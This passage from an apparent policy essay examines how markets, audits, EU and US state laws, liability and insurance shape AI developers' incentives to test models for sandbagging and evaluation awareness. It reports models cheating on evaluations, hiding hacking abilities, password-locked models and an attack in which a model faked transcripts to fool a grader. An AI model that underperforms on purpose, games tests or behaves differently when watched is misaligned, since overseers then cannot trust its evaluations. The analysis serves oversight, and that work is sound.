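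During a 12-day Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to jailbreak 26 models, and succeeded about 157,000 times. Gray Swan says it has paid out more than $1m in prizes across its competitions. By comparison, Shallow Review estimated that 10 to 50 people worked full-time on sandbagging tests, though full-time researchers are not equivalent to enthusiasts competing for prizes. Jailbreak contests can attract enthusiasts because everyone can see when an attack has worked.

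Better research on evaluation awareness would make the tracker's numbers more useful. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time on Gray Swan's test, 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, and about 30% when peralice's group measured it. Some of this variation may come from how easily the model recognises each test, as well as from differences between the tasks, and a buyer can't tell which figure is closest to the rate it will see in use. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the two companies' models took the top seven places for cheating least. If they are also better at noticing tests, their lead in real use could be smaller than it looks.

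Gray Swan also has commercial ties. It developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model came last on prompt injection. A December update to the tracker adds results for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that Gray Swan may also have an interest in improving the scores it publishes. Nvidia's poor result is some evidence that the partnership has not made Gray Swan more lenient. But because Gray Swan both ranks products and works with their makers, its impartiality will be questioned whenever a partner does well.

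### When the tested party chooses and pays the tester

The best evidence on how much these conflicts matter comes from audits of factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state already required many plants to have private auditors measure their emissions every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

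The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid all the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later visited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

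The results show how badly testing can go wrong when the tested party controls the tester's income, and that the damage is reversible. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, it is unclear which mattered most. Choosing auditors at random, for example, might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

An AI developer that can decide which evaluators to invite, for how long and on what terms has much the same influence over them as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor, even if it doesn't pay them. Honest evaluators can feel this pressure too, and METR's worry about deterring other companies is a mild example.

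Other parts of the experiment are harder to apply to AI. A technician can return to a chimney and measure what comes out, but nobody can look up a model's true ability and compare it with the test report. A central body could instead check the testers on models whose hidden abilities are already known. It could build some password-locked models, mix them with unlocked ones and see which testers identified the locked ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the testers got only two out of five right, so such a check might at first show mainly that the methods are poor, which would be useful to know before anyone relied on them.

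Random assignment also needs a fair number of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had plenty, but only a few organisations can test a leading AI model for sandbagging, and each has its own methods. If there were only three qualified evaluators, a developer would soon know them all, and each evaluator would expect to work with the same few developers again. A central fund would still help by taking the fee out of the developer's control and paying to train more evaluators.

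The biggest difference is that Gujarat's audits were compulsory and backed by a regulator. Once the readings became accurate, plants had a reason to cut their emissions, because the state could punish them. Accurate readings of a model's behaviour have much less effect when the developer can decide what to do about them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The two companies most involved in these tests have promised to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment.

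Embedding evaluators in the company could fix some of the problems from August, since they wouldn't have to negotiate for two days and then wait to be asked back. They could follow a model through training and notice when it starts to recognize tests more often, as o3 did before any safety training. They could also see models that the company never plans to sell.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that tests before release come too late for some dangers, because a developer may already be using the model internally or thieves may have stolen it. It also objected to relying on private tests by a few selected organisations without telling the public the results. The Hugging Face attack supports the first argument. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype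 that the company did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would never have covered it.

According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside AI companies. The clearest public sign of progress at OpenAI since the September promises has been the pilot review in which METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the company's safeguards before training resumed.

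This is a better result than a promise alone, and it came quickly. But the work is still a pilot, and it dealt more with security and monitoring than with sandbagging. There is no comparable public result from an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, though such work may go on for some time before anyone publishes it.

Whether embedding creates lasting demand for research on hidden abilities will depend on terms that the September promises left largely open. An evaluator that thinks the hacking model deliberately failed 130 challenges will need the right to train the model to find out. It will also need the right to publish its conclusion without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. The developer should not be able to replace it with a more lenient evaluator the following year. Without these terms, the evaluator will have better access to evidence but will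 still have the same reason to please the developer.

A developer can also stop inviting outside evaluators, just as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Evaluators could prevent that only if the law gave them a right of access.

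## Law, liability and insurance

A law can push developers towards research on sandbagging and evaluation awareness by requiring them to test their models, disclose what they find, submit to an audit, or pay for the harm their models do. These requirements have different effects on how much developers want to know about their models, and a duty to disclose can make them prefer not to know.

A duty to test will stop developers from skipping the search only if the expected fine exceeds the cost of searching. In the first invented example, a search costs the developer $6m on average. A $1m fine would therefore be too small even if the regulator caught every offender, but a $600m fine would be enough if it caught more than one in a hundred. The developer could still comply by testing the model for one afternoon with a simple prompt, so the law also has to set a standard of effort.

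A duty to disclose applies only to a developer that has found something to disclose, so it makes a finding more expensive. If publication would cost $20m in lost sales, the expected loss from searching rises from $6m to $7m. Polinsky and Shavell found that firms likewise learn more about ordinary products if they are allowed to keep bad findings private.

The effect of an audit depends on what the auditor may examine. An auditor who only checks that the developer ran its promised tests would pass a model that solved 20 of 200 hacking challenges, even if it could solve 150. An auditor who could repeat the tests with better tools might discover the difference, and a developer that expected this would have a reason to look for it before the audit.

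A developer can be liable whether or not it knew of the danger. If a hospital can recover its losses either way, the developer gains nothing in court by staying ignorant.

### Europe's standard for elicitation

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to test. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks to the public and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act.

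The Code covers sandbagging and evaluation awareness under deception. Its definition of deception includes the example of a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". The Code also lists a model's ability to recognise a test as a possible source of risk. A developer that password-locks its own model may fall outside the example, because the model does not have to detect the evaluation to underperform. The Code's separate rule against under-elicitation would still apply.

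The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises that rule as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Developers must also match what a malicious user could get out of the model, for example with better tools, more computing time or further training.

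The Code uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, which goes beyond common practice. The standard therefore rises as researchers publish better methods. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, could now reasonably expect a developer to try the training that recovered hidden abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, but not to detect sandbagging reliably. This also gives developers a reason not to publish a method they would then have to use.

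A developer that has signed must send the AI Office a report before it sells a model, with all the test results that matter for judging the risks. The report must describe how testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation. In the hacking example, it might assume that its testers missed 30 challenges the model could solve and count the model's score as 50 instead of 20. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, and a margin of 30 would still leave the model well below the threshold of 100.

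A developer has to update its report on a model, even after release, if new research seriously undermines the tests used to assess the model or shows that the risk assessment was wrong. This makes research on sandbagging more useful to the public, but also makes it a greater threat to a developer with a product on sale.

#### An exemption that a low score can earn

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the older one on simple benchmarks. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm, or know of any difference that would make it more dangerous.

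A model that sandbagged on those benchmarks might qualify for the exemption, and a developer that never investigated would not know of any difference. The exemption then removes several checks that could expose the mistake. The developer does not have to give outside evaluators access after release or publish a summary of its report. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, there are also exemptions from the duty to use outside evaluators.

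The Code's general standards for testing also apply to these benchmarks, which gives some protection against abuse. But the AI Office would have to check how carefully the developer ran the benchmarks on models the developer had already described as low-risk.

For other models, outside evaluators get better terms than METR had at OpenAI. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on sale, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. However, the developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the post-release terms do not include a right to train the model. Testers in the auditing game exposed Cedar by training it.

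#### Powers that are only months old

The AI Office can judge whether a developer's tests were good enough. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the Act, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A developer with $20bn in sales could be fined up to $600m. A fine of that size would make the search in the first example worthwhile if the Commission caught more than one offender in a hundred.

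The Commission is not known to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these powers, so developers have little idea yet how weak a sandbagging test would have to be for the Commission to act against them.

The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, so a small team could read every report closely. The team would need people who can recognise a poor test, and the leading developers are competing to hire the same people.

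### American laws and the developer's own promises

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500m that train very large models. These companies must publish a framework describing how they test for dangerous abilities, and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

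California's SB 53 mentions neither sandbagging nor evaluation awareness. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply even if its framework ignores sandbagging. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them.

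SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. If OpenAI did nothing about its promise to invest in rigorous tests for sandbagging, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken the law. But the promise is vague, so a breach would be hard to prove. OpenAI could also change its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Making promises enforceable also gives developers some reason to promise as little as possible.

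The penalty is at most $1m per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A developer whose model earned $3m a day, as in the earlier example, would earn that much in eight hours. Penalties for several violations could total more, and an official finding that a company had misled the public might harm it more than the fine.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that discovers its model sandbagged and then describes the low score as reliable has probably broken the law, whereas a rival that never looked could make the same claim in good faith. The word "reasonably" may limit that advantage, because a confident claim about a model's limits would be hard to defend if the developer had skipped a cheap and well-known test. As testing methods improve, publishing such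 a claim in a system card without using them could therefore become riskier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The state could then have challenged a release that relied on a bad test. The legislature later amended the law to resemble California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

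#### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Large developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires these audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois's maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

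Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. For hidden abilities, the value of that verification depends largely on what the developer has promised. If its framework commits it to test for sandbagging using further training, the auditor can check that it did so. If the framework commits it only to "appropriate elicitation", the auditor has little to check, and the model that solved 20 challenges may pass every year.

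The audits could still help, because an auditor who sees several companies' tests will notice when one company makes much less effort than the others. Auditors would also create steady demand for a standard way to test for sandbagging, because it is easier to sign off on a recognised procedure than on a developer's own judgement. But a developer that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat did.

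AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. This could help remove dishonest auditors, but honest auditors still need a test for sandbagging, and the bill did not set one.

#### A voluntary accord

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies face no legal penalty if they break it, and the reported terms include nothing about sandbagging or evaluation awareness.

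The accord might still lead boards to ask for evidence they would not otherwise see. A director who has to sign off on safety controls has a personal reason to ask whether a model could have deceived its testers. That would create some demand inside the company, though from the director's concern for the company's reputation rather than from customers.

| Law or agreement | Sandbagging or evaluation awareness | Who judges the tests | Maximum penalty |
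|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The Code covers both as deception | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Mentions neither | The developer; the attorney general can enforce its framework | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No specific duty in the template it shares with California | The developer; the attorney general enforces | $1m, then $3m |
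| Illinois, SB 315 | No specific duty in the template it shares with California | The developer; an auditor checks compliance from 2028 | $1m, then $3m |
| White House accord | Not in its reported terms | The company and its external auditor | None |

*Only the European rules set a standard for elicitation that does not depend on the developer's own framework.*

### Why some deception does not have to be reported

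Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

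This exemption protects developers that test their models for deception. Suppose a developer builds 100 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive it, and the model does so in eight. Without the exemption, the developer might owe the state eight reports. If each report cost $50,000 in legal and staff time, finding the deception would add $400,000 to the cost of the test. A rival that missed the deception with a worse test, or ran no test, would not pay this.

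Few companies would repeat Anthropic's suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 if they had to report every bad result to the state. The many reports about artificial scenarios could also distract the state from real incidents. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* questions whether the Office of Emergency Services will know what to do with reports of deceptive behaviour.

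#### The exemption may miss sandbagging

The exemption covers tests designed to elicit deception. A hacking benchmark is designed to measure hacking, so the developer may not be able to rely on the exemption if a model deliberately fails one.

It is unclear whether a developer would have to report that its model hid a hacking ability by giving wrong answers on a benchmark. A lawyer could argue that it would, because the benchmark is part of the developer's controls, since a low score leads to lighter safeguards, and the hidden ability raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer's lawyer could answer that the model only gave wrong answers and did not subvert anything. No court is known to have settled the question.

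If the first lawyer is right, the law gives developers a reason not to test for sandbagging. A developer that suspects its model held back could run a second test designed to expose sandbagging, and the exemption would cover whatever the model did in that test. But the result might show that the original score of 20 was a reportable incident. The 15 days to report it run from discovery, so a developer can avoid having to file a report by not running the second test.

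The Hugging Face attack raises a similar problem because it began in a hacking evaluation, not a test of deception. Nobody died, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53, so only the rule on deception seems relevant. It is debatable whether faking transcripts to fool an imagined automatic grader counts as deceiving the developer.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that, after late amendments, developers must report stolen models and loss of control only when these cause death or injury. Employees who work on these risks can still tell the attorney general about a test result if they reasonably believe it reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public, so the exemption doesn't allow a developer to silence its own testers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says Illinois also protects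 whistle-blowers and sets up confidential channels for them.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law uses definitions close to those in the California and New York laws. If the other two states use the same wording for deception, developers will have the same protection and the same uncertainty about sandbagging there.

A better rule would exempt all deception that a developer finds in a contained test from the 15-day deadline and require the developer to report it in a regular confidential summary instead. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and these would be a suitable place to report such findings. The public cannot obtain the summaries through the state's public records law, so honest reporting does the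 developer less commercial harm.

In the European system, test results go to the AI Office in the developer's report on the model, while incident reports deal with actual harm. A developer can therefore tell the regulator that its model sandbagged without filing an incident report, although the finding may still delay the release. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

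### Suing over an ability that nobody found

None of the three state penalties goes to the victims. If a criminal uses the hacking model against a hospital, SB 53 gives the hospital no right to claim the $1m. The hospital can still sue under ordinary law, but it would probably have to show that the developer was careless or that the product was defective.

The prospect of a negligence claim gives the developer mixed incentives to test. A report that the model was hiding its ability would help the hospital's lawyers, as in the Ford case. Having no report might also look careless, but only if a reasonable developer would have run the test.

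Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A hospital suing a developer could then ask why the developer had published nothing on sandbagging when Anthropic had. Developers would find it harder to plead ignorance each time a competitor did better research. Their February 2025 review of Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States found that none had adopted or proposed such a rule.

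The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the claim excessively hard to prove and the defect is at least likely. The maker may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because the maker itself was unaware of it. Research on sandbagging would gradually weaken that defence by making hidden abilities discoverable.

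The directive protects individuals, so an injured patient could claim under it but the hospital could not. A court would also have to decide that an undiscovered hacking ability is a defect, which is far from certain because a model that hacks effectively at a criminal's request may be working as it was trained to.

#### Rare disasters and untraceable ones

Liability encourages a developer to search only to the extent that it expects to pay for the harm. In the first invented example, a discovery would avoid $1,000m in expected harm to other people, but the search would be profitable for the developer only if it had to pay for more than $120m of that harm.

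If a hidden ability brings a one in ten chance of a $10bn disaster, the expected harm is $1bn. A developer that could afford $10bn and was certain to be held responsible would have ample reason to search for the ability. But if victims could trace only one such disaster in ten to the model, the developer's expected liability would fall to $100m, and it would lose $1m by searching.

The same average could also come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1,000bn disaster. If the developer could pay at most $50bn before going bankrupt, its expected liability would be only $50m, even if every victim won in court. It would then lose $3.5m by searching.

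| Possible disaster | Chance of tracing it to the model | Developer's expected liability | Value to the developer of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn, one chance in ten | 100% | $1,000m | $44m |
| $10bn, one chance in ten | 10% | $100m | −$1m |
| $1,000bn, one chance in a thousand | 100%, but it can pay only $50bn | $50m | −$3.5m |

*Invented figures. The expected harm to other people is $1,000m in every row.*

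Liability is therefore weakest for catastrophes, where the public has the most to lose from an undetected ability. Liability works better for visible misconduct, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to test doesn't have these limits, because a regulator can enforce it before anything goes wrong.

### Insurers and certificates

No insurer is publicly known to require a test for sandbagging or evaluation awareness, although an insurer that had to pay for AI disasters would seem to have a reason to buy this research. It could charge a developer less for good tests, as it might for a sprinkler system.

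Limits on insurance payouts may partly explain why insurers create little demand for this research. Suppose a policy pays at most $50m, and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would trigger the full payout. Its expected payout is $500,000. A test that halved the risk would save the insurer $250,000 on average, so the insurer would not pay $2m for the test, even if the disaster would cost everyone else billions.

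Insurers also set prices using past claims, and there is no record of claims caused by models that deliberately failed a test. An insurer may find it simpler to exclude this risk or charge everyone more. Charging everyone the same would also discourage developers from investigating the risk, for the reason Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe.

A legal requirement to carry high cover would increase the insurer's interest. With a limit of $5bn, the same 1% chance would produce an expected payout of $50m. Halving the risk would cut that by $25m, far more than the $2m price of the test. The insurer would still need to tell a good test from a poor one, and few insurers are likely to have the staff for that.

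Certification could create demand more directly. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private organisations certify AI models. An early version would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The certifier would have decided which tests were good enough, and a developer could have lost its certificate, but the bill did not specifically require a test for sandbagging.

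A developer would pay for a certificate that protected it from lawsuits. But a lenient test would suit the developer at least as well as a rigorous one, as it would under a reversed burden of proof. If certifiers competed for customers, a strict one might lose business to a lenient one, and victims could lose their right to compensation because the developer had passed a poor test. This risk would be smaller if a court could set the protection aside when the certifier had ignored a well-known method of finding hidden abilities.

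Existing certificates mostly cover matters other than sandbagging and evaluation awareness. The standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing risk without learning whether a particular model failed a test on purpose.

### Box-ticking, and how to make it harder

A common objection is that rules like these produce paperwork instead of knowledge. A developer could run the same weak sandbagging test every year because its auditor accepts it. Researchers might then find it harder to get funding for a better test, since the developer would already have met its obligation. A fixed test is particularly unsuitable here because models may learn to recognise it.

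To reduce this problem, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, propose in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. In the hacking example, the developer assumes that a model which solved only 20 challenges could not have solved 100. To defend that assumption, the developer would have to show that its testers tried hard enough and that the model was not holding back.

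This leaves the developer free to choose its methods, but the developer cannot simply repeat last year's test if someone has since shown that a model can fool the test. Developers would then have a reason to buy research on sandbagging, because they might need it to defend a low score.

Barnett and Thiergart think the defence is easier for some dangers than for others. When the worry is misuse, testers can have better access than any criminal, including a version of the model without refusal training and the right to train it further. If they cannot get the model to do something dangerous, a criminal with an ordinary account probably can't either. When the worry is that a model will act on its own, testers have to find the true limit of its abilities, and a model that strategically underperforms may prevent them. Barnett and Thiergart did not know how a developer could justify assuming that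 a model was not underperforming in this way.

A rule that halts development when a developer's justification is inadequate could, if applied strictly to models that might act on their own, stop the leading companies until somebody solves a problem that may have no complete solution. People who fear a catastrophe may welcome that. Others will object that it blocks useful models because of a danger nobody has shown they pose. The rule would also put pressure on reviewers to accept weak arguments.

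Casper and colleagues defend a milder approach. They distinguish rules about what a company may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about the process it must follow, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence may be a reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to introduce rules that produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and documents that regulators can read in full.

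They expect companies to complain about the cost, and reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They also respond to the fear that new evidence will lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits, arguing that a democratic society should not be protected from information about the products it uses. That is a good argument from the public's point of view, but it doesn't reassure a developer, which would be paying to produce evidence that could later be used against it.

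The European Code already contains part of both proposals, since it requires developers to justify their decisions and describe what would invalidate them. The AI Office could go further without halting development. It could ask developers to state how many of a model's failures they believe were genuine, and why, and to count the rest as successes, much like the upper bound in OpenAI's framework.
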